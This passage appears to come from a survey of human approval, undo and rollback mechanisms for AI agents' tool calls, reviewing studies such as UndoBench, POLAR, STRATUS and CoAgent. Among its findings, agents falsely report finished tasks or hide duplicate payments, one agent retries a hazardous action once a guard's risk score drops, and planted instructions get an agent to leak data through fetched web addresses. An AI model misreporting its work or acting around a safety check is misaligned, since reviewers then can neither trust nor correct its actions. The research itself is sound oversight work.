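Such mistakes are easy to make because the right label can depend on the circumstances. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with 1,500 euros for a trip. It books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Each booking succeeds, but together they exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel but not the flight, which is non-refundable. Labeling all flight bookings reversible would be right for some fares but wrong for this one.

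Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, drafted labels for 536 tools on a five-level scale of how well someone could undo their effects. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, the draft differed from levels derived from the suppliers' hints. Sufi then rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and matched the draft for only 75. Most of the other ratings were more cautious than the draft. The differences often concerned whether outsiders might already have seen a change, or who had the power to reverse it. The match rate shows that the same definitions can lead to quite different labels, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since neither set of labels is known to be right.

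Tests also contradicted one draft label, which classed a Git commit as exactly reversible. The documented way to undo a commit did not restore an unfinished merge.

Few suppliers provide useful labels. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools on public servers that use the Model Context Protocol. About a quarter had no labels, and only 12.9% had a meaningful label for whether their changes were destructive. A company would therefore have to write most of the labels itself. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unknown tool as irreversible and ask for approval. This is a sensible default, but it increases the number of approval requests.

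Correct labels do not help if the agent can bypass the adapters. Cordon makes bypassing them harder for commands, because its sandbox lets commands write only to the temporary folder and contact only approved addresses. When Cordon only records the use of an unsupported plugin, the plugin's effect has already happened by the time anyone reads the record.

### When only some of the effects go out

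If the reviewer approves the billing task and the adapters class both refunds and emails as irreversible, Atomix has to release all 80 actions as a batch, which it does one at a time. If one fails, Atomix retries it a limited number of times and then stops, leaving a record of what went out and what failed.

Trofimov and Novikov explain that if a lasting failure occurs after one effect is released but before the next, the only choices are to commit without a required effect or abort with effects that nobody can recall. A better design for Atomix or Cordon could not avoid this, because payment providers and mail servers generally can't prepare an action before committing it.

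The risk grows with the number of effects. If each release has an independent 1% chance of failing permanently, all 80 succeed with probability 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%, so a single transaction would stop partway more often than not. If each customer's refund and email had their own transaction, each transaction would have about a 2% chance of a problem. On average, fewer than one of the 40 customers would need attention, and the others would be unaffected.

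A reviewer who approved a flight and a hotel together may not want the flight alone, so approval software should ask in advance what to do if release stops partway. Atomix's record contains the facts needed for that decision, but it is available only after the first effects have gone out.

### What the agent can do with "queued"

The system has to respond to a tool call even when the action is held and has no real result yet. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) explains that a widely used chat interface requires a response to every tool call before the conversation can continue. Atomix responds that the action is queued.

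A "queued" reply is enough for a confirmation email at the end of a task. In the combined stress test by Mohammadi and colleagues, the irreversible confirmation was the last step, so the agent never had to plan around a missing result. Cordon's shadow copy avoids the problem for files, because the agent can read what it has just written. But if an agent emails a supplier to ask for a price and receives only "queued", it has to stop or guess the price.

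Other systems handle the wait differently. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal assistant that stops at the tool call and saves the request until the user answers. This keeps the agent from guessing, but the task can take hours if the user is away. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) gives the agent an identifier for the pending approval, lets it work on something else, and notifies it of the decision. This saves time only if the agent has other work that doesn't depend on the answer. *MemTX* (2026) refuses an irreversible call while the plan behind it is still provisional, and tells the agent why. The agent can commit or abandon the plan and then try again. One advantage of this approach is that the agent is less likely to mistake a refusal for success.

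Agents have often handled missing results badly. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 language models two or three tasks at once and told them after each call that the result was not yet available. A model could switch to another task while it waited. The best performer, GPT-4.1, got every task right in only 38% of cases. A common mistake was to continue a task before the result it depended on had arrived. The score doesn't isolate the effect of waiting, because handling several tasks at once is also difficult, and current models are much stronger than those tested. Still, a "queued" reply could easily lead an agent to make the same mistake.

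The wording of the reply can affect how accurately an agent reports its work. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied commands that ask a question before they act, such as whether to delete a file. If nobody can answer, some of these commands skip the action but still report success. Across 225 runs with five older models, agents falsely claimed to have finished the task 34 times. When the software instead kept the command waiting, interrupted it and gave the agent a brief notice, the number fell to 20. It fell to 9 when the software also told the agent which program had been waiting and what it had asked. By analogy, a "queued" reply should state that nothing has gone out, that no result exists yet, and that any step that needs the result must wait.

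Even a clear reply can't give the agent information that doesn't exist yet. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent negotiating for a user can't learn how the other side will react without sending an offer. If the system holds the offer until the whole task is ready, the negotiation never starts. The reviewer must instead approve the offer separately or set limits in advance, such as a maximum price.

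If a person must approve every outgoing message, the minimum number of approvals for a long task depends on how often the agent needs an outside reply before it can decide what to send next. The billing agent can send 40 emails after one approval because none of them depends on a reply. An agent that makes five successive offers to one supplier needs five approvals, and if each takes half an hour, the reviews add two and a half hours.

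## Experiments: undoing an agent's actions after they happen

An agent that needs real results can't always wait for approval, so several research teams let agents act immediately and worked on ways to undo the effects. Their experiments apply to late refusals, because a reviewer who objects to a completed action can only ask for it to be undone.

### A compensation for every step

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga to a team of language-model agents. In one travel example, a user wants to visit Berlin and Cologne from San Francisco for at most $5,000. A model drafts itineraries and the user chooses one. The software turns the chosen itinerary into five bookings, each with a matching cancellation, and records which bookings depend on which. If the flight to Berlin falls through, the software cancels the hotel and train that depended on it. Separate agents check each step because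 models are poor at finding their own mistakes.

The cancellations run automatically. The user doesn't make another decision until the software presents a revised plan, and by then they may already owe some cancellation fees.

In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four planning problems, with no real bookings, to four models, including Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1. In one problem, friends must reach a wedding by 3 pm, and at 1 pm an accident triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver set off for the airport just after 1 pm, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. Chang and Geng's system, SagaLLM, addresses this with an external log that the model cannot rewrite. This is sensible, because a model that has lost track of an action is unlikely to undo it correctly. However, the results are case studies without success rates, and they don't show SagaLLM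 reversing anything in the outside world.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, object that SagaLLM relies on a model to find each compensation and fill in its inputs. RAC logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for another tool that could do the job, and as a last resort undoes the logged calls in reverse order. To undo a call, it uses the compensation that developers have declared, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and asks a model only if they haven't declared one. On complex problems, recovery by a model took between 1.5 and 8 times as much time and text processing as RAC.

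RAC also makes the risky assumption that any tool for which it finds no compensation had no effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification. A tool that sends email has no real compensation, so RAC could skip the sent emails and still report a complete rollback.

### Repairs that must not make things worse

STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from a different team than Cordon's, is a system that repairs failures in cloud services. It takes the safer approach of rejecting any action it cannot undo. If an agent tries to delete a file, the tools move it to a backup volume instead. One agent carries out a repair of up to 20 commands as a single transaction. If the repair fails, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. Only one agent may change the system at a time.

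To decide whether a repair has failed, STRATUS compares the severity of the problem before and after:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × breaches of service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁ to w₃ are positive. The transaction commits if the severity has not risen. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the earlier state. In one example, the severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30 because the agent installed a faulty version of a program, so STRATUS restores the state with severity 15. In another, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, and STRATUS keeps the result.

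The rule applies only to the state at the end of each transaction. In both examples, the repair begins by shutting down every running copy of the program. STRATUS hides this stage from its other agents, but customers would notice the outage. Undoing the repair would not recover the requests that failed during it.

STRATUS solved far more problems when it could undo its failed attempts. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, it solved 9 of 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with 3 when it had to retry from the state a failed attempt had left, and 2 when it had a single attempt. The next best agent solved 6. The sample is small, but comparing retries with and without undo isolates the benefit of undo well. The full system averaged about 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 for a single attempt.

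On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. This result is less convincing because in eight problems STRATUS restarted the failing components and the test software did not reapply the fault. A wrong setting in a real system would probably remain after a restart.

STRATUS's rule could not replace a reviewer in the billing task. If the agent refunded the wrong 40 customers, no machine would become unhealthy and no alert would go off, so the transaction would commit. The undo agent also relies on nobody else having changed the system since the repair began, and a reviewer who rejects the agent's changes hours later can't count on that.

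### Searching for an inverse before acting

*POLAR* describes a system that checks before each call whether the agent could undo it. Someone first writes rules stating whether and how each tool's effects can be reversed. When the agent requests a change, the software searches these rules for a sequence of actions that would reverse it. The software scores each step from 0 to 1 and uses the lowest score for the whole sequence. If that score is below 0.80, or no sequence exists, the software refuses the call.

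For a compensation, the score is the rule-writer's confidence multiplied by one minus the loss. With a confidence of 0.95, a loss of 0.1 gives a score of 0.855, so the call goes ahead. A loss of 0.2 gives 0.76, so the software refuses the call. The software never tests the reversal by running it, so even a high score does not prove that the reversal would work.

The tests used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Six models attempted 150 runs in each field, with and without POLAR. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and field. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a 0-to-1 scale, but the two strongest lost points. On the shop tasks, the score of gpt-oss-120B, a strong model, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

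The shop results illustrate a problem with using reversibility to judge whether an action is right. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls across all the runs, and in the shop it most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request. A reviewer could have approved these even though they are hard to reverse.

Weak agents may have benefited because POLAR stopped them from acting, rather than because it searched for an inverse. In a separate airline test with most of the rules removed, POLAR refused almost every change, and the agent's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full rules. The study measured only task scores and did not check which blocked calls would have caused harm.

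POLAR can ask the user for consent instead of refusing, but the paper withholds the results for that option because the surviving records conflict.

### When the confirmation gets lost

To undo an action, software needs evidence that the action happened. In the earlier example, that evidence is missing because the confirmation of the 23rd refund never arrives. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this failure.

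Sah and colleagues ran each task twice from the same starting point. One run was normal. In the other, the outside service made the requested change but the agent received an error. A recovery counted as successful only if the agent completed the task with no missing or duplicate effects. The researchers assessed recovery only in pairs where the normal run succeeded, which separated the ability to recover from the ability to do the task.

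The main study contains 2,880 such pairs from 12 workflows that include payments, databases and messages. The agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs, but recovered in only 46.72% of the cases where they had completed the normal run. With naive retry, which repeats a failed call up to three times, 53.33% of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

Idempotency keys raised the recovery rate from 42.77% with naive retry to 53.49%. The gain was limited because a key prevents a duplicate only if the service recognises it. Of the 12 services, three recognised the key, six ignored it, and the other three had some protection of their own. Git, for instance, rejects a second release tag with the same name.

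The number of trials with duplicates fell from 512 of 960 with naive retry to 436 with keys. All 76 duplicates that the keys prevented were in two payment workflows. In five of the workflows where the service ignored the key, every trial produced a duplicate. The overall benefit of keys was statistically uncertain because there were so few workflows.

Because the main study used small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Sah and colleagues repeated it with two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. These completed 79.20% of normal runs, but with naive retry they recovered in only 21.48% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Keys raised this to 33.20%. With the same models, changing all 12 services to recognise keys raised the recovery rate to 97.24% and eliminated the duplicates.

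The timing of the failure also matters. Sah and colleagues tested the commercial models on four workflows in which a failure could occur before, during or after the change. Besides retries and keys, they tried a local journal, which records the agent's calls but can't query the service, and a method that checks the service before repeating a call.

| Method | Recovered after a failure before the change | During the change | After the change, confirmation lost |
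|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Local journal | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Check, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

If a call hasn't changed anything yet, repeating it is safe, and all the methods do about equally well. A change that stops halfway is much harder to repair. Checking first allowed recovery only in the cloud workflow, where the agent could see that the new version of the program was already running and go on to the next step. In a storage workflow, the check didn't detect an unfinished upload, so the agent started another. In the Git workflow, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked further changes.

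### What a better model can fix

In many UndoBench trials, a fixed rule repeated the failed call. A capable model might do better if it decided for itself whether to repeat the call. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this with nine recent models in 25,930 runs on six simulated services, instructing the models to perform every action exactly once.

When only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models checked whether the action had already happened before retrying it, and they produced a duplicate in 0.5% of runs. Weaker models produced a duplicate in 18% of runs.

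The same strong models failed much more often when checking could not show whether an earlier request would go through. For example, a refund request may time out while it is still travelling to the provider. The agent looks for the refund, finds nothing and sends a new request, and both go through. The strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of these cases, and in 74% of cases where the network itself delivered a request twice.

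Li proves that no agent can avoid the problem of delayed requests by checking alone. The agent can't distinguish a request that has vanished from one that will arrive later. It must eventually resend a vanished request to finish the task, so it will also resend a request that is delayed for longer than the agent waits, creating a duplicate. Waiting works only if the agent knows the longest possible delay, which few services publish.

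An idempotency key removes the dilemma because the service ignores whichever copy arrives second. When Li added key support to every service, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had either sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier point may also write a slightly different request, which the service treats as new. If the software calculates the key from the request's contents, as UndoBench's did, the key changes too. This method can also give separate requests the same key. If a customer were owed two separate refunds of 90 euros, for example, the provider would pay only one. In the billing task, the software should therefore assign one key to each entry on the approved list and not let the agent handle the keys.

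Duplicates are also easy for a reviewer to miss. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, Li's agents reported that they had completed the task. A reviewer who reads such a report and then asks to reverse the refund may recover one payment without learning of the other.

### How many actions need a person

Some tools are safer to use without approval than others. Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into five classes by what would happen if an action were a mistake. Their counts come from a draft list of 536 tools.

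| Class | What recovery would take | Tools | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | 333 | Existing permissions apply |
| R1 | Exact restoration from a saved state | 31 | Existing permissions apply |
| R2 | Compensation at a limited, known cost | 18 | Ask a person |
| R3 | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask a person |
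| R4 | Impossible | 115 | Ask a person |

Class R1 has three requirements: someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the user or agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sufi's AI-assisted review suggests few tools meet all three, since Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools the draft had placed in this class.

To see what the classes would mean in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counted how often their software would have paused to ask a person. In 949 of these runs, someone had planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read. The other 1,209 were ordinary.

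The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the responsible action in 29 of them. Their software would have paused before all 29. A simpler rule, requiring approval for any action that changes something, would have caught 18. Catching the other 11 depended on treating web visits as a way for data to leak out. An agent can put a secret into the address of a page it fetches, so an action that looks like reading can release information that no undo can take back.

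The ordinary runs would have produced 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that succeeded would have finished without any request. Sorting actions by reversibility caught more attacks but did not reduce interruptions. Saving copies of files, so that the agent could edit them without asking, removed one of the 1,904 requests.

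The replay involved no reviewers, so it can't show how many of the 29 actions a person would have refused.

### Restoring old data over newer work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undo works when a colleague has made changes since the agent's action. They had an agent edit a text file and then tried three ways of reversing the edit. The first restores the whole saved copy. The second does so only if the file has not changed since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the agent's changes.

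| Later changes | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Also erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits the same line | Also erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

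The results were the same for all four versions of the file. Restoring a saved copy is therefore a dangerous way to undo changes to a shared document, even though it brings back the earlier text perfectly.

In Git, the agent made a commit and a colleague then added another. To undo the agent's commit, a standard command moved the history back one step, which removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. A guard prevented this mistake by first checking whether the agent's commit was still the latest. Because it wasn't, the guard left the history for a person to sort out.

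In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted the colleague's row. A test that compared only the states before and after would still have passed, because the database had returned to exactly its original state.

SQLite's rollback command could not undo an update, because the tool had already committed the change before returning its result. A conditional update worked better because it restores the old value only if the row still holds the value the agent wrote. This update reversed the agent's change without affecting a colleague's change to a different row. When the colleague had changed the same row, it left the newer value in place.

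These tests covered a few prepared cases in which people and agents took turns. Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens if a colleague saves a change while the undo is running.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on details that are not in the tool's name. When an agent used a "close tab" tool on a browser tab containing an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored a draft in a rich text editor.

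### Refusing the billing task the next morning

Suppose the company lets the agent carry out the whole billing task at 6 p.m., and the reviewer rejects it at 8 a.m. the next day. What can the company still undo?

The company could use conditional updates on the 40 changed rows, but these work only on rows that nobody has changed since. At the update rate in the earlier example, only about 16 would still hold the agent's value after half an hour, and practically none by morning, unless updates were much rarer at night. The company could still correct the balances by reversing the amount of each change.

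Before asking customers to return their refunds, the company should check the provider's records, because the agent's report may omit duplicates.

Undoing an action can also go wrong. If the company adds 90 euros back to a customer's balance and the confirmation gets lost, repeating the request could add another 90. Compensations therefore need idempotency keys as much as the original actions do. Sah and colleagues included failures during compensation in their list of faults but did not test them.

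Finding everything the agent changed may be difficult too. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier and passing it to every system the task touches, so that software could later find each change and reverse it. It also notes that researchers have not studied coordinated rollback across the files, databases and web services that a single agent may use. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on long-running agents and found only 27 with any rollback mechanism. None measured whether a system could undo a tool's effects after the agent's authority had lapsed, which could easily happen overnight.

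Corrections to the 40 emails should wait until the company decides what to do about the refunds. Otherwise, the corrections may need correcting too.

A reviewer's late refusal is therefore most useful for changes inside the company's own systems that nobody has yet read or built on. The company can ensure that nobody has done so only by hiding the changes from everyone else until the reviewer answers, which amounts to holding them back before commit.

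## Experiments: previews, database branches and agents working in parallel

If a company hides an agent's changes until a reviewer decides on them, the reviewer has to judge them from a preview or a private copy of the data, and either can mislead. The preview may predict the wrong result, the agent may have chosen the copy from dozens, and other agents may change the live data during the review.

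### When predictions help and when they don't

The easiest preview to produce is a language model's guess at what a tool call will do. Using a model in place of real tools goes back to ToolEmu, a test bed for agents from 2023. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether such guesses make agents safer. Agents running on four models worked through simulated office and household tasks under three settings:

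- The agent received no predictions.
- The agent could ask a second model what an action would lead to, and could ignore the answer.
- The software asked the second model about every eligible action, blocked those it rated too risky and told the agent to revise them.

The second model was normally a copy of the agent's own model. The table shows the office-task results on a scale of 0 to 100. The safety score measures how well the agent followed rules about tools, data and the flow of information.

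| Model | Safety: no predictions | Optional | Compulsory | Tasks completed: no predictions | Optional | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Optional predictions lowered the safety score for Qwen and GLM. Qwen's score also fell, by 5 to 6 points, when two other models made the predictions, so its drop is probably not due to chance. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for a prediction on the household tasks, yet it completed 22% of them safely with the option and 27.5% without it.

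Mandatory checks raised the safety score of all four models on the office tasks, but the models had to process about six times as much text. On the household tasks, only Gemini completed clearly more tasks safely with the checks, and GLM completed clearly fewer.

Some agents treated a prediction of no risk as permission to act. In one run, an agent about to submit a compliance report asked for a prediction because it could not undo the submission. The prediction found no violation, the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. In a household run, the guard stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and advised it to switch the strip off first. The strip had no switch the agent could use, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the guard rated the risk at 0.45, below its limit of 0.7, and allowed the action, although the strip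 was still live. A human reviewer can make the same mistake when a refused request comes back with the hazard unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues also had seven models predict risks in recorded runs. Several missed many more risks when predicting a few steps ahead, even when their overall accuracy held up. Accuracy is a poor guide because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that labels every action safe is right 95% of the time but catches none of the risky ones. A reviewer who sees a "low risk" label therefore needs to know what share of risky actions the model catches.

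Another test changed what the compulsory guard told the Qwen agent. When unrelated text replaced the explanation but the verdict stayed the same, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Reversing the verdicts as well produced a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without the completion score.

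### Running the action in a copy instead

In the last variant, the software ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. This replaced predictions with observed results, but clearly helped only one of the three models. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with predictions to 82.4 with the copy, and its task completion also rose slightly. Qwen and GLM each scored slightly lower on safety than with predictions.

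One likely reason is that each trial run covers a single action. It can show that a draft contains no personal data, but the agent may add some in the next step. The trial also reveals only the problems the safety checks look for. In the billing task, running one row change in a copy would confirm the customer's new balance but would not show that the agent was about to include the same customer again.

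Language models made all the decisions in these tests, so the study can't show whether people would use an accurate preview better than Qwen or GLM did.

### When a trial result may stand in for the real one

Once a reviewer approves the result of a trial run, the company can either run the action again on the live system, where the outcome may differ, or put the trial result into effect. In *TomasuLLM*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked out what the second option requires, although their aim was to speed up coding agents. These agents spend much of their time waiting for tests and builds, so TomasuLLM predicts their next tool calls and runs them early in private copies. If the agent then makes one of those calls, the result may already be available.

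The software uses an early result only if it passes four checks:

1. The agent has asked for exactly the call that ran in the copy.
2. Every file the call read is still the same version, and every file it looked for and did not find is still missing.
3. The recorded output is intact and leaves out details, such as clock times, that would differ from run to run.
4. The changes the call made can still go into the live state with the same outcome.

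In one run, TomasuLLM checked a file's syntax early, and the agent then edited the file. A second check detected the edit, so TomasuLLM reran the syntax check. Missing files also matter, because a program that finds no settings file may use default settings. If somebody creates the file later, the old result no longer holds.

Calls such as network messages, restarts of a shared service and final submissions never run early. The software also does not reuse a call's result if it could not trace everything the call read.

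Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 decisions about early results and found that the software had wrongly accepted none, which puts the error rate below about 0.075% with 95% confidence. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a renamed folder or a random number in the output. The checks rejected 13, and the software had made the other seven calls wait or kept them from running early.

An approval system could use the same checks, with the first comparing the call with what the reviewer approved. TomasuLLM can make its copy the live state if nothing else has changed since it made the copy, so what takes effect is exactly what ran in the trial. For approvals, this would be safer than running the action again.

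The tracing covers files that local programs touch, so it would probably miss a billing database on another server. The 40 refunds and 40 emails could not run early, so the company would still need its list of pending work for them.

### Copies of a whole database

For the 40 rows, the company could use a database branch, a separate version of the database that the agent can change freely. Copying everything for each branch would be slow, so most systems use copy-on-write. A new branch points to the original's data. When the agent changes something, the system copies only the affected block and leaves the original unchanged.

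Suppose the 20,000 customers fill 200 blocks of 100 rows each. If the agent's 40 rows lie in 40 different blocks, the branch stores 40 new blocks and shares the other 160. If the rows lie next to each other, the branch stores only one or two new blocks.

Agents already create most new branches on Neon, a hosted version of PostgreSQL. Databricks, which owns Neon, reports in *State of AI Agents* (2026) that agents created 97% of new branches in October 2025, up from 0.1% two years earlier. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) report in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* that agents on Neon created 20 times as many branches as people and rolled back 50 times as often. They don't explain how they counted, but the figures suggest that agents try changes and then discard them by rolling back about two and a half times as often per branch as people do.

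*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tests how well databases handle this. It simulates five kinds of work, including software development, data cleaning and a search through many possible plans. None of the six systems and methods tested finished all five within two hours. Dolt, a database modelled on Git, finished three. Neon finished one, partly because its service allowed only 20 live branches at a time. Neon completed 33 of the search's 1,000 steps, and Dolt completed 170.

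Neon gives each branch its own computing resources, which keeps queries fast but makes new branches slow to start. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but its reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. According to *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), many of the tested systems took seconds or minutes to create a branch.

These delays matter much less for approval than for search. The billing task needs one branch, and the minute it takes to create is short compared with a ten-minute review. The limit on live branches could be a bigger problem. If agents submit five tasks an hour and reviewers take four hours to answer, 20 branches are waiting at any time, which would use up Neon's allowance unless the company could suspend some of them.

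A reviewer also needs to see what changed. *BranchBench* lists Dolt as having built-in ways to compare two branches and merge one into another, and Neon as having neither. On Neon, the approval software would have to work out the old and new rows itself. After approval, the company would have to repeat the changes on the live database, perhaps by rerunning the agent's script on data that has since changed. The benchmark had no other users changing the data, so it didn't test how well any system merges an approved branch into a busy database.

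Agents also work with things outside the database. *Agentic Data Environments* gives the example of an agent that uses a Python program to try out new table layouts. If the agent goes back to an earlier branch of the database, the program may still have the discarded layout in memory. The branch therefore has to include the program's memory and files. An outside service such as a payment provider would have to offer versions of its own data. Otherwise, the agent would need a replay or a prediction of the service's behaviour, with the weaknesses that Zhao and colleagues found.

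### Reviewing one branch among many

Liu and colleagues imagine an agent that has to find a new crew for a delayed flight. It tries many plans, each with dozens of database updates, and presents them to a person, who decides. Having alternatives can give the reviewer a real choice, which a single proposal doesn't. But nobody can read hundreds of branches, so the agent or an automatic test has to narrow them down first.

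That selection can make a bad result look good. Suppose the agent has misunderstood the task, so every branch is wrong, and the test mistakenly passes 5% of wrong branches. If the agent tries once, a wrong branch reaches the reviewer 5% of the time. If it tries 50 times and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrong branch gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An agent's attempts usually resemble one another, so the real figure would be lower but would still grow with the number of attempts.

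The reviewer sees only a branch that passed the test, and it looks the same whether it was the first attempt or the fiftieth. The approval request should state how many branches the agent discarded and which test it used to choose. The company could also run a second test that the agent didn't use to choose the branch. If that test also passes 5% of wrong branches, independently of the first, it would stop 95% of the wrong branches that passed the first.

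When several branches pass, the differences between their results are the most useful thing to show the reviewer. If one version of the billing task refunds 40 customers and another refunds the same 40 plus three more, the reviewer should check those three first.

### Two correct agents and a wrong result

The problems so far have involved one agent and its copies, but companies often run several agents at once. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of the code changes proposed by agents overlapped in time with other proposals. In a sample of 747 pairs, the changes conflicted 19.8% of the time when both came from the same agent product and 41.7% when they came from different ones. Git can report such conflicts, but *S-Bus* (2026) found that without any control, four agents writing to the same item silently overwrote one another in all 20 trials.

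Other conflicts involve no overlapping change at all. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, describe two agents on a Kubernetes cluster where an update had put three programs on a faulty version. Agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to prepare a canary for one of the three, called geo. A canary is a trial copy that later receives a small share of the real traffic. In a measured run, the work went as follows:

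1. Agent A listed the programs and found the three faulty ones.
2. Agent B looked up which version geo was running, and found the faulty one.
3. Agent B created the canary with that version.
4. Agent A repaired the three programs on its list, which didn't include the canary.

Both agents reported success while the canary was still on the faulty version. Agent A's final check listed the canary, but the agent judged it outside the task. No alarm went off, because the canary would receive no traffic until the next release.

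If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up on the right version. The agents changed different objects, as did the two refunds that overspent one reserve, so first-committer-wins would not catch the conflict. If two reviewers had each compared one agent's work with its instructions, both could easily have approved.

### What locks and retries cost

Databases prevent such results with locks or with optimistic control, which lets transactions run freely and restarts any that conflict. Lyu and colleagues tested both methods on agents, using ten tasks from two existing benchmarks. They wrote a second task to conflict with each and ran every pair ten times under each method. For locking, they used two-phase locking (not the same as two-phase commit), in which an agent locks what it reads or changes and keeps the locks until it finishes.

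| Method | Average speed compared with one agent at a time | Time for the canary example | Canary's final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 50.2 s | Right |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 s | Faulty |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | 53.1 s | Right |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 63.7 s | Right |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s | Right |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locking prevented most of these failures but lost nearly all the gain in speed, because the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per run on average. In a deadlock, each agent waits for a lock that the other holds. In the canary example, both agents began by reading widely. Agent A's lock on the list of programs stopped agent B from adding the canary, and agent B's lock on geo stopped agent A from repairing it. The software cancelled agent B's work and restarted agent B after agent A had finished.

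Optimistic control was slower and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one after the other. Agent B had inspected the whole cluster at the start, so every repair by agent A counted as a conflict. The software threw away about 32 seconds of agent B's work, although only the canary's version was wrong.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports an extreme case in which one agent edited a document while another reviewed it. Both locking and snapshot isolation discarded the reviewing agent's commit in every session.

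Lyu and colleagues designed their pairs to conflict, so their figures don't measure how often unrelated agents would conflict. Conflicts can cause delays even when nobody has to review anything. In the canary example, locking alone made agent B wait about 21 seconds.

### Telling the agent what changed

Unlike an ordinary transaction, an agent can work out whether a change affects its plan, and CoAgent uses this ability. In the canary example, the software detected that agent A had changed geo after agent B had read it, and notified agent B of the new version. Agent B checked geo again, concluded that only the canary's version was affected, and corrected it with one command. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after agent A's change, compared with about 29 seconds under optimistic control.

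The notices must go in only one direction. Suppose that x and y both start at 8, one agent has to set x to half of y, and another has to set y to half of x. If each agent is notified of the other's changes, both values become 4, then 2, then 1, and the agents never stop. CoAgent, like Atomix, therefore gives the agents a fixed order. The first agent sets x to 4 and ignores changes to y. The second is notified of the new x, sets y to 2 and finishes, with the same result as if the two had worked in turn.

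Changes take effect immediately, since nobody can make a private copy of a running cluster. Each tool has to declare what it reads, what it changes and, where possible, how to undo its changes. If changes arrive in the wrong order, the software undoes them and applies them again in the right order. Tools that send mail or make payments can't undo those actions, so they must wait until every agent earlier in the order has committed.

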